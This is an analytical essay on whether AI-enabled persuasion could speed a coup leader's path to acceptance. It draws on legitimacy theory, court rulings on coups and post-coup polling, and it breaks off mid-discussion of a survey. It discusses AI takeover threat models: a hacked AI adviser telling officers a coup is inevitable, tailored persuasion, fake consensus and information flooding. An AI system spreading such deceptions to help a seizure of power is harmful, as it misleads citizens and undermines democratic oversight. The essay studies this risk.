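# Could AI persuasion shorten the time a new ruler needs to gain legitimacy?

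## What it means for a new ruler to be accepted

A seizure of power means taking or keeping control of a state by breaking its rules. Soldiers can do this by arresting the government, or a sitting president by ignoring a lost election. The physical part tends to be quick. *The Anti-Coup*, Sharp and Jenkins's handbook on nonviolent resistance to takeovers, puts the usual limit for a successful coup at forty-eight hours. Getting tax offices, regiments, courts and households to treat the new ruler as the government is slower and harder to see.

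People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how that slower part would go if the person seizing power had very capable AI systems. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a small group or even one person could take over an established democracy. Its scenarios assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a president can often act before any check takes effect, because court cases, legislation and elections take months or years. A court that later finds the action illegal may also find that it can't be reversed.

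Skeptics reply that nobody can hurry a population into accepting a ruler, because officials and military officers make up their minds at human speed, however fast the AI is. The full argument has four steps. It is reconstructed here from the work of different writers, and none of them should be held responsible for all of it.

1. A seizure lasts only if enough people accept it.
2. That acceptance takes weeks or longer to form.
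3. AI cannot shorten the wait by much.
4. So a window for reversal stays open, during which courts, legislatures, soldiers, crowds or foreign states can still undo the seizure.

Sharp and Jenkins come closest to steps 1, 2 and 4. They point out that holding a railway yard gives no control over transport if the railway workers will not run the trains. After seizing the buildings, new rulers always need time and effort to consolidate, even when nobody resists, and that time makes a defense possible. Sharp and Jenkins do not estimate how many weeks this takes, and they do not discuss AI. The three successful defenses they describe (Berlin in 1920, Algiers in 1961, Moscow in 1991) each ended in less than a week. These cases show that defenders have some time to act, but they are weaker evidence that this time lasts long, since the defenders won by moving almost at once.

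Step 3 has the weakest support. The LessWrong essay argues that people overrate "superpersuasion", meaning AI so convincing that it could win over nearly anyone. That partly supports the skeptics, but the essay also concludes that a leader seizing power can do without mass persuasion, because he mostly needs opponents to be too frightened or unsure to resist. Tom Davidson, one of the Forethought report's authors, challenges step 1 in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, arguing that sufficiently powerful AI might replace the people whose cooperation a ruler now needs.

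### Four kinds of acceptance and a forecast

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "acceptance", which covers several things that form at different speeds.

Compliance is doing what the new ruler orders for any reason, including fear. Acquiescence is weaker than compliance, since the person does not resist but also does not believe the ruler deserves to rule, and may do nothing to help. Approval means telling a pollster, or showing in public, that one favors the ruler or the seizure of power. Legitimacy is the belief that the ruler has a right to be obeyed.

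People often confuse these with expectation of survival, which is a person's estimate of how likely the new ruler is to stay in power. Someone can expect the ruler to stay in power without liking it.

This example follows four people in a fictional country for the first hundred days after a general arrests the elected cabinet.

| | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | Compliance: forwards the day's receipts as ordered, to keep her job | Compliance, for the same reason | Compliance, for the same reason; she still thinks the general is a criminal |
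| Colonel | Acquiescence: keeps his regiment in barracks and answers neither side; gives the general even odds of lasting | Compliance: other commanders have declared for the general, so he raises the odds to nine in ten and posts guards where headquarters wants them | Compliance: the odds now look better still; he has never thought the general had any right to rule |
| Judge | None: orders the cabinet's release | Compliance: takes the new oath of office, which he believes to be unlawful | Compliance: applies the general's decrees and privately regards them as void |
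| Shopkeeper | Acquiescence: closes early and stays at home | Approval: hangs the general's portrait in her window, as her neighbors have | Legitimacy: pays the new sales tax even on cash that no inspector could trace, because she thinks the government has a right to it |

By day 10 the general has tax revenue, a guarded capital, a judge who has sworn an oath, and portraits in the shop windows. None of the four people who provide these believes he has a right to them, but a foreign reporter who counted oaths and portraits could easily conclude that they do.

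Suppose that on day 101 a rumor spreads that a northern garrison has mutinied. The colonel obeyed because of his odds, which have just changed. The clerk will want to know who will pay her next month. The shopkeeper keeps paying her tax. This fits the view of Max Weber, the German sociologist whose account of legitimacy most social scientists start from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he thought that faith in a social order makes for more stable behavior than self-interest or habit does. A ruler therefore has good reason to want legitimacy eventually, even if he can get through his first weeks without it.

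This is a problem for the four-step argument. Step 1 is most convincing when "acceptance" means compliance and acquiescence, because a state stops working when officials ignore orders and soldiers fight back. Step 2 is most convincing when the word means legitimacy, which took the shopkeeper a hundred days. Hume observed in *On Government* in the eighteenth century that habit consolidates this kind of acceptance. The argument works only if the same kind of acceptance is both necessary for a seizure to survive and slow to form.

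Sharp and Jenkins hold that coup leaders need legitimacy immediately, and that endorsements from people such as religious leaders, respected politicians and, in some countries, royalty help to supply it. But they say the wider population need only be "supportive, confused, or just passive". If confusion is enough, coup leaders do not have to wait for people's beliefs to change.

Skeptics can reasonably answer that compliance without belief is fragile. The colonel who came over on day 10 because the odds favored the general can leave on day 101 for the same reason, so the window may stay open longer than it appears from the quiet streets. How much that helps depends on whether anything shifts the odds.

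Beliefs about who will win are easier to manipulate than beliefs about who has the right to rule. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by creating an impression of inevitable success. It imagines plotters hacking an AI adviser that most of a country's officers consult, so that it tells all of them at once that the coup has broad support and its outcome is already settled. Rose Hadshar, who also co-wrote the report, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs an interview podcast, that in some past coups a single battalion has taken a country because everyone else concluded that it had already won. In both examples, people change their minds about who will win, which can happen in an afternoon, without coming to think that the plotters deserve to rule.

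### Legitimacy as a belief and as a standard

*Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay on the philosophy of legitimacy, opens with the questions of why people put up with others' power over them and whether they should. Writers use the same word, "legitimacy", in answering both, which causes much confusion.

Weber's account of legitimacy concerns why people accept a ruler. He considers a regime legitimate when the people living under it believe that it is. They may believe so because the order is old, because they have faith in the leader, or because they trust that the regime is legal. Since legitimacy in this sense is a belief, in principle a survey could measure it and propaganda could produce it.

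Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, calls Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy is only belief, he argues, then a government's legitimacy depends on how good its publicity is, and the communist regimes of Eastern Europe would have fallen in 1989 because of poor public relations. He proposes instead that power is legitimate when people's beliefs would justify it, whether or not they have drawn that conclusion themselves. In Britain, for example, election results had drifted further from the parties' shares of the vote, while the public believed in representation as firmly as before. On his account, the electoral system was losing legitimacy before the public acknowledged it.

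Beetham sets three tests, and power is legitimate to the extent that it passes them:

- Rules. The ruler acquired power, and exercises it, according to established rules, whether written law or custom.
- Justification. Beliefs that rulers and ruled share can justify those rules. The beliefs concern where authority properly comes from, what qualities a ruler should have, and whether the arrangement serves a common interest.
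- Expressed consent. People under the ruler perform public acts that count as consent in their society, such as swearing an oath or voting.

A ruler can fail each test separately, and GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy* lists Beetham's term for each failure. He calls it illegitimacy when a ruler breaks the rules, a legitimacy deficit when there is a gap between the rules and the beliefs that should support them, and delegitimation when people withdraw their consent.

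The invented general fails the test of rules on Monday morning, and how people feel about him later can't change how he took power. He also does badly on justification because, like most coup leaders, he claims to act for the people while abolishing the elections through which they could choose someone to act for them. Beetham concludes that military regimes may win support and even be stable, but can never acquire legitimacy. He compares legitimacy to a tripod, of which a military regime has only one leg, performance.

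The general can make some progress on consent quickly. Beetham holds that acts of consent create a commitment whatever their motive, so the judge's reluctant oath on day 10 creates some commitment even though the judge thinks it unlawful. A ruler could collect a great many oaths in ten days, but the general lacks a regular way for people to give or refuse consent.

If an AI system persuaded the whole country in a week that the general had the right to rule, he would be legitimate by Weber's definition but still a usurper by Beetham's. Weber's definition is more useful for a question about persuasion, because persuasion works on beliefs, and a soldier deciding whether to obey goes by what he believes rather than by what a theorist would conclude.

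Beetham's criticism still matters for how to read the evidence. He thinks it is a mistake to judge whether power is legitimate by asking people, who may not know what the word means. He would look instead at laws, shared values and public acts. A more basic problem is that when a ruler jails his critics, some people tell pollsters they approve of him because they are afraid.

### Three routes for AI, and how researchers measure persuasion

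People who worry about AI and takeovers have proposed three ways AI might speed up some kind of acceptance. In personalized messaging, an AI system talks with each person separately and fits its arguments to what that person cares about. Manufactured agreement uses fake accounts or fake content to make support for the ruler look wider than it is. Flooding fills information channels with so much material that people struggle to find or believe unwelcome facts. This is one way to create the deliberate confusion and distraction that Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours.

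The three methods affect people differently. A conversation can try to change what someone thinks is right. Fake support works mainly on people's expectation that the ruler will survive, and on their wish not to stand alone. Flooding can work without convincing anyone of anything, because people who can't work out what has happened will often acquiesce by waiting to see what happens next.

Researchers usually test whether a message persuades by running a randomized experiment. For example, a computer might randomly assign half of 2,000 volunteers to spend ten minutes with an AI system that argues for an emergency decree, and the other half to chat with it about gardening. The gardening group is the control, which shows how people would have answered without the persuasion. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. If the volunteers chose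 their own topic, those who picked politics might already have leaned toward the decree, so a difference between the groups afterwards would prove little.

If 46 percent of the first group then support the decree, against 40 percent of the gardeners, the effect is 6 percentage points (pp). A report could just as accurately say that the AI raised support by 15 percent, because 6 is 15 percent of 40, but that sounds more dramatic. Many studies ask for a rating from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. An effect of 6 points is then the difference between two average ratings, and it could mean that nearly everyone's rating changed slightly or that a few people's ratings changed a lot.

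The researchers' choice of outcome also matters. Asking people whether they support a decree measures approval, while asking whether the government has the right to issue it comes closer to measuring legitimacy, though Beetham's doubts about asking still apply. Neither question measures compliance, which requires recording what people do after the conversation, such as whether they sign, pay or turn up.

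## Why legitimacy is said to need time

The skeptics' second step, that acceptance takes weeks or longer to form, is at its strongest for legitimacy.

The classic account of how usurpers become rightful rulers is in the section *Of the objects of allegiance* of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume wrote that nearly every royal house and republic began in usurpation or rebellion, and that "Time alone gives solidity to their right". He explained this by habit. People are generally disposed to obey some government, because they would be worse off with none, but that disposition does not determine which one. After obeying the same people for a long time, they come to feel that they owe obedience to those people in particular. Hume thought this was very slow. A man feels that a horse is his soon after he gets it, but a century is barely enough to remove every doubt about a new government.

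Hume allowed that where no form of government has a long history, holding power now can be enough for legitimacy. Most Roman emperors had no better claim than the support of the legions, and he found it absurd to conclude that Rome had no lawful government for centuries. But he added in a note that present possession is not enough to defeat long possession and established law. It mostly decides between claims that are otherwise about equal. His concession therefore helps a colonel who takes power in a country that has had five coups in thirty years much more than it helps someone who overthrows an old democracy, which has the sort of title Hume ranked highest.

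Hume also thought that people accept a ruler's extra powers sooner than they accept a new ruler. His example was France, where kings had held absolute power for only about two reigns, yet the French already found it absurd to talk of their own liberties. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, connects this with Hume's view of property, in which the owner of a tree comes to own its fruit because people's minds pass easily from the tree to the fruit. If Hume is right, a president who stays in office after losing an election needs less time to gain legitimacy than a general who arrests the president and takes power.

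Long rule doesn't guarantee legitimacy either. Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, imagines a usurper who governs for ten or twelve years without a revolt or complaint, and whose subjects then welcome their old prince back with joy. The house of Lancaster ruled England for about sixty years, yet its rival's supporters kept multiplying.

If legitimacy takes this long to gain, usurpers who lasted must have survived their early years without it. Hume explains that a usurper does this by stopping his enemies from learning how many they are. Even the men who carry out his orders may want him gone, but none of them knows what the others intend. Hume calls this ignorance "the sole cause of his security".

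Time also matters for several reasons. A ruler who survives looks stronger, people who keep obeying form a habit, and courts, voters and foreign governments take a while to decide whether to accept the ruler. Persuasive messages might replace the wait in some of these cases but not in others.

### Surviving as evidence of strength

A colonel might think the general is equally likely to be strong, and certain to hold on, or weak, with a 10 percent chance of falling on any given day. A weak ruler has about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten days (0.9 to the tenth power). If the general is still in power on day 10, the colonel should put the chance that he is strong at about 74 percent. If he is still in power on day 30, that rises to about 96 percent.

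Now suppose that on day 1 the colonel hears and believes a report that the capital's main garrison has declared for the general. He would be twenty times as likely to hear this if the general were strong as if he were weak, so he should immediately become 95 percent confident that the general is strong. Without the report, he would need about four weeks of waiting to become that confident.

It is hard to get the colonel to believe such a report. Suppose a genuine one has an 80 percent chance of appearing if the general is strong and a 4 percent chance if he is weak. The colonel then learns that the general's staff will forge a report half the time when no genuine one exists. His chance of hearing the news is now 90 percent under a strong general and 52 percent under a weak one, so he learns about as much from hearing it as he would from five quiet days. These figures are invented, but in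 general forgeries lose most of their value once people expect them, while it is hard to fake still being in the palace on day 30.

All of this concerns the colonel's expectation of survival and leaves his view of the general's right to rule untouched.

### Habit and the appearance of age

Messages can do less to speed up habit, which forms through repetition. A clerk who forwards receipts once a day has done so ten times by day 10, however many messages she has read. But some of people's respect for old governments may come simply from thinking that they are old, and psychologists have tested the effect of giving people that idea in a sentence.

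*Longer is Better*, a 2010 University of Arkansas paper by Scott Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall, describes five experiments. In the first, people compared two university degree requirements. The researchers chose at random which to present as the existing rule and which as a proposed change, and varied how long they said the existing rule had been in force. People rated the existing rule more highly the older they believed it was.

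The participants may only have been wary of change, so the next experiment did not ask anyone to choose. According to Pacific Standard's *Lure of Tradition*, 91 students at the University of Maine read a short essay that said acupuncture was 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 years old. Students who were given the higher figures viewed it more favorably. That could be reasonable, since a useless treatment might have died out. The researchers then tested things whose age is a poor guide to their quality. They showed 29 students an abstract painting dated either 1905 or 2005, asked others to judge the beauty of an oak tree, and gave a third group chocolate from a brand that had supposedly been on sale for 3 or 73 years. Again people preferred whatever they thought was older. None of the chocolate tasters mentioned the brand's age when explaining their ratings. The sample for the painting was very small,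 but the same pattern appeared in all five experiments.

Blanchar and Eidelman (2013), in *Perceived system longevity increases system justification and the legitimacy of inequality*, asked about legitimacy directly. People judged capitalism more legitimate when a timeline made its foundations look older rather than younger. In a second study, Indians and Americans both judged the Indian caste system more legitimate when the researchers described it as more longstanding. The Americans had presumably never lived under the caste system, so a habit of obeying it can't explain why its age mattered to them.

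In these experiments, then, a claim about age had some of the effect that Hume attributed to time. The general can't say that he has ruled since 1937, because everyone remembers that he took power last week. But he can say that he is restoring something old, such as the constitution as its founders meant it, the monarchy, or the army's traditional role as guardian of the nation. Such a claim of continuity might shorten the wait for legitimacy. A radio announcer can make it without AI, but AI could adapt it to each listener.

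I would not put much weight on this for a new regime, however.

 

Capitalism and the caste system are both old, so the researchers were only making old systems seem older, and participants heard no opposing arguments. A new government faces listeners who know its age and opponents who keep reminding them of it. *Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality* (Blanchar and Eidelman, 2021) also found that people differ in how readily they treat long existence as a sign of rightness. A quicker process may matter more. Studies by the psychologist Kristin Laurin suggest that people start to rationalize some changes as soon as they take effect.

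### What courts have asked for

Judges have had to decide when a usurper's orders become law, and many long relied on the theory of the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. In this theory, a law is valid because a higher law authorizes it. A parking rule rests on a statute, and the statute rests on the constitution. Nothing stands above the constitution, so lawyers must presuppose that people ought to follow it. Kelsen called this presupposition the basic norm, which Rasool (2019), in *An Analysis of the Supreme Court of Pakistans Application of Kelsens Grundnorm*, describes as the foundation of the validity of all a legal system's rules. If a revolution succeeds and people mostly follow the new rulers' orders, the old presupposition no longer fits the law people actually follow, so a new one replaces it and the new rulers' orders become valid law.

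Pakistan's Supreme Court applied this idea in *State v Dosso*. President Iskander Mirza imposed martial law on 7 October 1958, six days before the date set for the hearing, according to the encyclopedia article *Dosso case*. On 27 October, twenty days after Mirza imposed martial law, the court endorsed the seizure, holding that a successful coup was a recognized way of changing a constitution. But General Ayub Khan removed Mirza that evening and made himself president, according to an account in The Lex. Rasool argues that courts have applied Kelsen inconsistently and often against his own explanations.

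Later judges required more before they would accept a seizure of power as lawful. In *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad* (2001), five judges of Fiji's Court of Appeal reviewed earlier rulings before deciding whether a seizure of power in Fiji had changed the law. In one of those rulings, the Privy Council in London refused to treat Ian Smith's government in Rhodesia as lawful almost three years after it had broken away from Britain, because Britain was still trying to regain control and might succeed. On this reasoning, an ousted government can delay a usurper's legal status by continuing to contest the takeover.

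The Seychelles ruling, by contrast, suggests that a new regime can become lawful within weeks. Four years after the coup of June 1977, a taxpayer argued that the new regime's tax decrees were void. The court upheld them. Its president, Sir Michael Hogan, thought the regime had probably won enough acceptance to be lawful by 28 June 1977, about three weeks after the coup, though he wrote with the hindsight of four quiet years. The court also held that legitimacy, once gained, applies retroactively from a regime's first day. Hume had noticed similar reasoning in later generations, who treated Julius Caesar as an emperor rather than a usurper because emperors followed him.

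In *Mitchell v Director of Public Prosecutions*, which arose from Grenada's 1979 revolution, Justice Haynes set four conditions for treating a revolutionary government as lawful:

- It is firmly established and has no rival.
- People by and large obey it.
- They obey because they accept and support it, and not merely from fear.
- It does not appear oppressive and undemocratic.

Haynes did not want to teach ambitious officers that holding power for a few years would make their rule lawful. He thought the passage of time might or might not show that people accepted a regime, and he refused to rely on anyone's unsupported claim that they approved. McIntosh's *Kelsen in the 'grenada court'* places Justice Liverpool closest to Kelsen among the judges. Liverpool thought the regime had become lawful.

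The Fijian case began on 19 May 2000, when George Speight and his armed supporters took the prime minister and cabinet hostage. Ten days later the military commander, Commodore Frank Bainimarama, took over and declared the constitution abolished. He then stressed continuity. His decrees kept large parts of the constitution in force, judges and civil servants stayed in their posts, and this was announced in a newspaper advertisement. An interim civilian government followed in July.

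That government asked the court to recognize it. IACL-AIDC Blog's *Landmark and Limitations* (2019) reduces the court's test to two questions of fact: whether a rival government exists, and whether the people accept the new one. The court put the burden of proof on the regime and set a high standard. It counted both time in control and elections as evidence. It required "acquiescence", but meant something stronger than not resisting, since obedience out of fear would not count.

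The regime's affidavits came almost entirely from officials, who said the state was functioning. The court was not persuaded, reasoning that tax and land officials would have kept doing their jobs whoever was in charge, and that "passive compliance" proved little under a seven-month-old government that restricted protest. The other side filed five volumes of affidavits, including statements from the trade union congress, the law society and a Hindu organization with 200,000 members. The elected government was willing to return and claimed the support of at least 44 of the 71 members of the lower house. On 1 March 2001 the court ruled that the constitution was still in force.

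Courts would have responded differently to manufactured agreement. In Lesotho, a court that upheld a 1986 coup counted street celebrations and the lack of any evidence of discontent in the regime's favor. A regime could produce similar evidence by faking crowds online and silencing critics. In Fiji, the same tactics would have met opposition in court from many real organizations, and the regime's restrictions on protest counted against it.

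A strict test only matters, though, if the people with guns accept the result. Fiji's interim government had promised to do its best to return to constitutional rule if it lost in court. Even so, the ousted prime minister did not get his job back, and the interim prime minister won the election held later that year. Bainimarama seized power again in December 2006. The Court of Appeal of Fiji ruled against him in *Qarase v Bainimarama* on 9 April 2009, twenty-eight months later. The next day the president abolished the constitution and dismissed the judges.

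A new ruler can gain legal standing within days, as happened in Madagascar. After weeks of youth-led protests, an elite army unit sided with the demonstrators and President Andry Rajoelina left the country. On 14 October 2025, parliament voted to impeach him, Colonel Michael Randrianirina announced that the military was taking power, and the High Constitutional Court invited the colonel to act as head of state. He took the oath of office on 17 October.

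| Seizure | Time until the ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 1958 | 20 days | Lawful |
| Rhodesia, 1965 | Almost 3 years | Unlawful |
| Seychelles, 1977 | About 4 years | Lawful from the start |
| Grenada, 1979 | About 6 years, after the regime had fallen | Not recognized as lawful |
| Fiji, 2000 | 9 months | Unlawful |
| Fiji, 2006 | 28 months | Unlawful |
| Madagascar, 2025 | Same day | Endorsed |

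The regimes that waited longest did not do best. The two fastest rulings both favored the people who had just taken power, and a court surrounded by soldiers has reason to rule quickly and in their favor. Madagascar's court also had an easier decision because many people had turned against Rajoelina before the colonel took power. The ruling is little evidence of whether those people thought the colonel had a right to replace him, but it shows that legal procedure doesn't have to take weeks, with or without AI.

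### Elections and foreign recognition

Hogan thought that fair elections were probably the most convincing proof that people accept a regime. Such elections are hard to hurry, since parties need time to organize and voters to hear from them. But the new ruler usually chooses the date, and he may prefer to wait. Randrianirina spoke of a transition lasting up to two years. Persuasive messages can't replace a fair vote, though they might make people more patient about not having one.

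Foreign recognition takes no fixed amount of time. The United States took sixteen years to recognize the Soviet government, but when an acting president took office in Brazil after a coup on 2 April 1964, President Lyndon Johnson sent him good wishes the same day. The timing depended on what Washington wanted. Recognition can matter at home too, since the Fijian judges noted that other countries had approved of Lesotho's 1986 coup but not of the takeover in Fiji. Foreign officials get information from their own embassies and intelligence services, so messages aimed at the public are unlikely to hurry them much. They can also move quickly against a new ruler, as the African Union did when it suspended Madagascar the day after the colonel took power.

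## How quickly new rulers have been accepted without AI

Many seizures of power succeed or fail within days. *Media Reports of Coup d'etat and Democratic Attitude in Neighboring Countries* (Osaki and Shoji, 2025) cites a dataset of 488 attempted military coups between 1950 and 2022. In 237 of them, the plotters took power and kept it for at least ten days, which the dataset counts as success. Turkey's attempted coup of July 2016 failed overnight, and the men who removed Venezuela's president in April 2002 held power for about two days.

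In roughly half of these cases, enough soldiers and officials complied to keep the new rulers in power past day ten, almost always without help from AI. Public opinion is harder to determine because pollsters rarely conduct surveys during a coup, although they did in Peru.

### Peru in 1992 and Guatemala in 1993

On 5 April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress, suspended the constitution and ordered a mass firing of judges and prosecutors. Political scientists call this a self-coup, because an elected president uses it to take powers that belong to other branches of government. The army backed Fujimori and sent tanks through the streets to show its support, as Conaghan's *The Permanent Coup* (2005) recounts.

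The polling company Apoyo had results from Lima within 48 hours of Alberto Fujimori's 1992 self-coup in Peru. According to Infobae's *30 years of Alberto Fujimori's self coup* (2022), 71 percent approved of dissolving Congress and 89 percent wanted the judiciary restructured. Members of the dissolved Congress rallied behind a rival president, Máximo San Román, but street polls in late April found little support for him. Fujimori's approval was still above 60 percent a year after the coup, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Year Later, Peru's Leader Defends Coup* (1993).

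If "acceptance" means approval, the skeptics' claim that it takes weeks is wrong for Peru. But Peruvians had approved of something fairly limited. The Christian Science Monitor's *Peruvian Opposition Fails to Sap Wide Support for Fujimori Coup* reported another poll that April, in which 90 percent favored a return to constitutional government. In *Popularidad del autogolpe*, the Peruvian pollster Alfredo Torres (2012) puts approval of the coup at 80 percent. He adds that later surveys helped to explain this support by showing that people had understood the measure as temporary and expected an immediate election for an assembly to write a new constitution.

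Fujimori had originally planned to hold a plebiscite to confirm public support and then govern alone until 1995. After the United States threatened to cut its aid and the Organization of American States threatened sanctions, he reluctantly agreed to the election of a new congress. The election took place that November.

The opinion that pollsters measured in those 48 hours had also probably been forming for years. A Western diplomat told The Christian Science Monitor that Fujimori had spent many months discrediting Congress and that the campaign had worked. Mauceri (1995), in *State Reform, Coalitions, and The Neoliberal Autogolpe in Peru*, attributes the coup's popularity to growing disenchantment with the established parties of both left and right.

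President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala tried much the same thing thirteen months later. According to Martínez's *The Coup All Knew Was Coming*, Fujimori's example had inspired him, and the Guatemalan press had been predicting a similar coup since Fujimori's. On 25 May 1993 Serrano dissolved Congress and the Supreme Court and suspended many civil rights. He promised a referendum on constitutional reform within 90 days, gave the salaries of members of Congress to local hospitals, and backed away from an unpopular rise in electricity prices.

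He also controlled what Guatemalans could read and hear. Police surrounded the daily newspapers, and for three days every radio station played the same marimba, mambo and jazz, broken up by government announcements. A few people smuggled newspapers out under their clothes, and others photocopied them.

Street interviews are the main evidence of what people thought, and they are much weaker evidence than a poll. The Christian Science Monitor's *But Many Are Happy to See `Corrupt' Congress Thrown Out* (1993) describes a jade seller who confidently praised the closing of Congress, then wavered when he heard that a well-known retired general opposed it. Serrano had the public's acquiescence from the start. Martínez thought most people saw the coup as a fight between leaders and would take no risks to defend members of Congress, whom they considered thieves.

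The Constitutional Court, however, reviewed the decree on the day Serrano issued it, without waiting for a case, and declared it unconstitutional. The judges needed others to enforce their ruling. Larios Hernández, in *The Court as a Stronghold for Democracy*, attributes its enforcement to strong public opposition and the backing of the army and business. Business leaders had money at stake because foreign governments had cut their aid at once, the currency was falling, and exporters feared losing their preferential access to the American market. Envío, a Central American magazine, judged that the main business federation, CACIF, held the real power among Serrano's opponents.

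The army's position is less clear. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1993) claimed that the high command had led the coup. Martínez thought that the idea was Serrano's and that the generals had little to lose by going along, since they could decide the outcome if he failed. The defense minister said the armed forces were completely united behind the president. But in The Christian Science Monitor's *Guatemalans Struggle to Restore Democracy*, an analyst in touch with officers said that colonels and those below them were unhappy, and that the army was waiting to see how the public reacted.

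As the second week began, local analysts quoted in the same article thought Serrano would most likely push his plan through, as Fujimori had. One expected people to tire of resisting within about six months. Almost as soon as the article appeared, the defense minister announced that Serrano had stepped down, on 31 May according to Larios Hernández and on 1 June according to others. The vice president then tried to take over and lasted three days. On 5 June Congress elected Ramiro de León Carpio, the human rights ombudsman, who had escaped over his roof when police surrounded his house on the morning of the coup.

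In *Self-Coups* (1998), Cameron calls the attempts in Peru and Guatemala "strikingly similar", but they differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of public approval, which only Peru's president had. Peru's army openly committed itself, while Guatemala's avoided committing itself. Guatemala's highest constitutional court ruled against President Serrano within hours. Serrano had also faced two months of protests over prices and student bus fares, and a group of citizens and politicians had publicly accused him of corruption the day before he acted. Even in Peru, nobody can tell from the polls whether public approval kept the army loyal or whether the sight of tanks encouraged people to approve.

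Contempt for Congress was common in both countries, so it cannot have been enough to save a self-coup. Control of nearly all broadcasting for a week was not enough either. The Guatemalan analysts' forecast shows that even people who follow events closely can wrongly expect a self-coup to survive.

### Polls in Burkina Faso and Niger

Burkina Faso had two military coups in 2022. Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba overthrew the elected president in January, and Captain Ibrahim Traoré overthrew Damiba on 30 September. The data company Premise surveyed 550 people while the second coup was still under way. *Burkina Faso's Latest Coup* (2022), its report dated 3 October, found that 36 percent strongly supported the coup, 24 percent somewhat supported it and 33 percent were neutral. That leaves about 7 percent who opposed it or would not answer.

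After soldiers in Niger detained President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023, a poll for The Economist put support for the coup at 78 percent. Most respondents were educated men, and many lived in the capital.

Neither figure is a good estimate of what the country thought. Premise used a convenience sample, meaning it asked people who were easy to reach instead of choosing them at random, and most of them were men. Suppose educated men in the capital are 10 percent of a country's adults, and 80 percent of them support a coup, compared with 50 percent of everyone else. True support is then 53 percent, but if these men make up 70 percent of the sample, the poll will show 71 percent. Asking ten times as many people in the same way would make the result look more precise without correcting the error.

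Fear distorts answers even when the sample is good. If a quarter of the 47 percent who do not support this imaginary coup tell the interviewer that they do, a survey with a perfectly representative sample will show about 65 percent support. Economists and political scientists call this preference falsification. It does not always favor the new ruler. While two officers are still fighting for power, the safest answer is to claim no opinion. In the Premise survey, 34 percent said they neither supported nor opposed Damiba's leadership and another 19 percent preferred not to answer. Some of them may have been indifferent, but a cautious person would have answered the same way.

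Still, the results would have to be very distorted to show 60 or 78 percent support if the public was hostile. Both coups probably had substantial support within days, though nobody can say precisely how much.

### Acceptance that existed before the coup

Some of this support existed before Niger's coup. Tuki (2023), in *What does the population in Niger think about a military government?*, used a survey conducted in 2022, a year before the coup, by Afrobarometer, a research network that interviews nationally representative samples across Africa. In that survey, 50 percent of Nigeriens approved of the army coming in to govern the country, up from 32 percent in 2020, and 43 percent disapproved. Niger had an elected president in 2022, so respondents had less reason to feign support for military rule than they would after the coup.

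The same survey asked people whether the armed forces should never intervene in politics, or may legitimately take control when elected leaders abuse power for their own ends. In Niger, 69 percent chose the second option. Support after the coup was 78 percent, only 9 points higher, and a sample full of educated men from the capital could account for that gap.

Jepson, a researcher at the polling company ORB International, reports even higher figures from the months before coups in the region, when 70 percent of people in Niger and 68 percent in Burkina Faso preferred army rule.

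| | Niger | Burkina Faso |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred army rule in the months before a coup (Jepson) | 70% | 68% |
| Approved of army rule (Afrobarometer) | 50%, in 2022, under an elected president | 70%, in September and October 2022, under military rulers |
| Supported the coup, shortly afterwards | 78% | 60% |

The questions differ too much for the gaps between rows to be meaningful, but the table shows little sign that the public changed its mind in the week of the coup.

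Supporting soldiers also did not mean opposing elections. In ORB's last poll before the coup in Niger, 81 percent supported having elected leaders, and 60 percent thought in July 2023 that the country was going in the right direction. Opponents of the coup were among the first people on the streets afterwards, and they clashed with the security forces before the celebrations began.

Many people elsewhere in Africa hold both views, as Nigeriens do. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) reports that in the 39 African countries Afrobarometer surveyed between 2021 and 2023, 66 percent of people rejected military rule, yet 54 percent would accept the military taking power from elected leaders who abused it. In the 22 countries with available data from a later round, in 2024 and 2025, a large majority of those who would accept a takeover wanted the soldiers to hand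 power to a new elected government and return to barracks.

A coup leader can gain some legitimacy quickly, because many people already believe that soldiers have a right to remove a bad president. A general who can present the president as bad can draw on that belief from his first broadcast, but these people have not granted him a right to go on ruling. Yekple and Mitkov point out that recent coup leaders have stayed anyway. Those in Chad and Gabon held elections that entrenched them in power, and none of the other African coups between 2020 and 2025 had led back to civilian rule.

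Existing acceptance of army rule also varies widely between countries. Africa in Fact, a magazine on African governance, reports average approval of 28 percent across the same 39 countries, ranging from 4 percent in Mauritius to 76 percent in Mali. Its analysis links each additional successful coup in a country's past with about 9 percent higher odds that a person expresses greater approval, a small effect that would raise approval from 28 percent to about 30. Failed coups had no clear association with approval. Living under army rule may make people more used to it, as Hume would have expected, or coups may succeed more often where people already tolerate army rule. The magazine adds that some people in countries under military rule may express approval because they are wary of speaking freely.

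Most recorded cases of fast approval come from countries where the public had already lost patience with civilian politicians, so they are a poor guide to what would happen in a stable democracy. A general who took power in Mauritius would therefore have far less public frustration to draw on than one in Mali.

### Surveys interrupted by a coup

When a poll taken after a coup is compared with one from a year earlier, other events may also have changed people's minds. Researchers get a much better comparison when a coup happens during a survey, as it occasionally does. Interviewers travel the country on a schedule set in advance, so if nobody knew when the coup would come, people interviewed the week before should resemble those interviewed the week after, except that the later group has lived through the coup.

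Afrobarometer interviewed 1,200 people in Burkina Faso between 20 September and 12 October 2022, and Traoré took power there on 30 September. Interviews almost stopped for three days and then continued as planned. In *Coups and social trust*, Brailey, Harding and Isbell (2024) compared the people interviewed before 30 September with those interviewed after 2 October. The later group was somewhat more urban and less Muslim, so the researchers adjusted for this. They also found no sign that the results came from a deadly attack on a convoy four days before the coup, or from two wins by the national football team.

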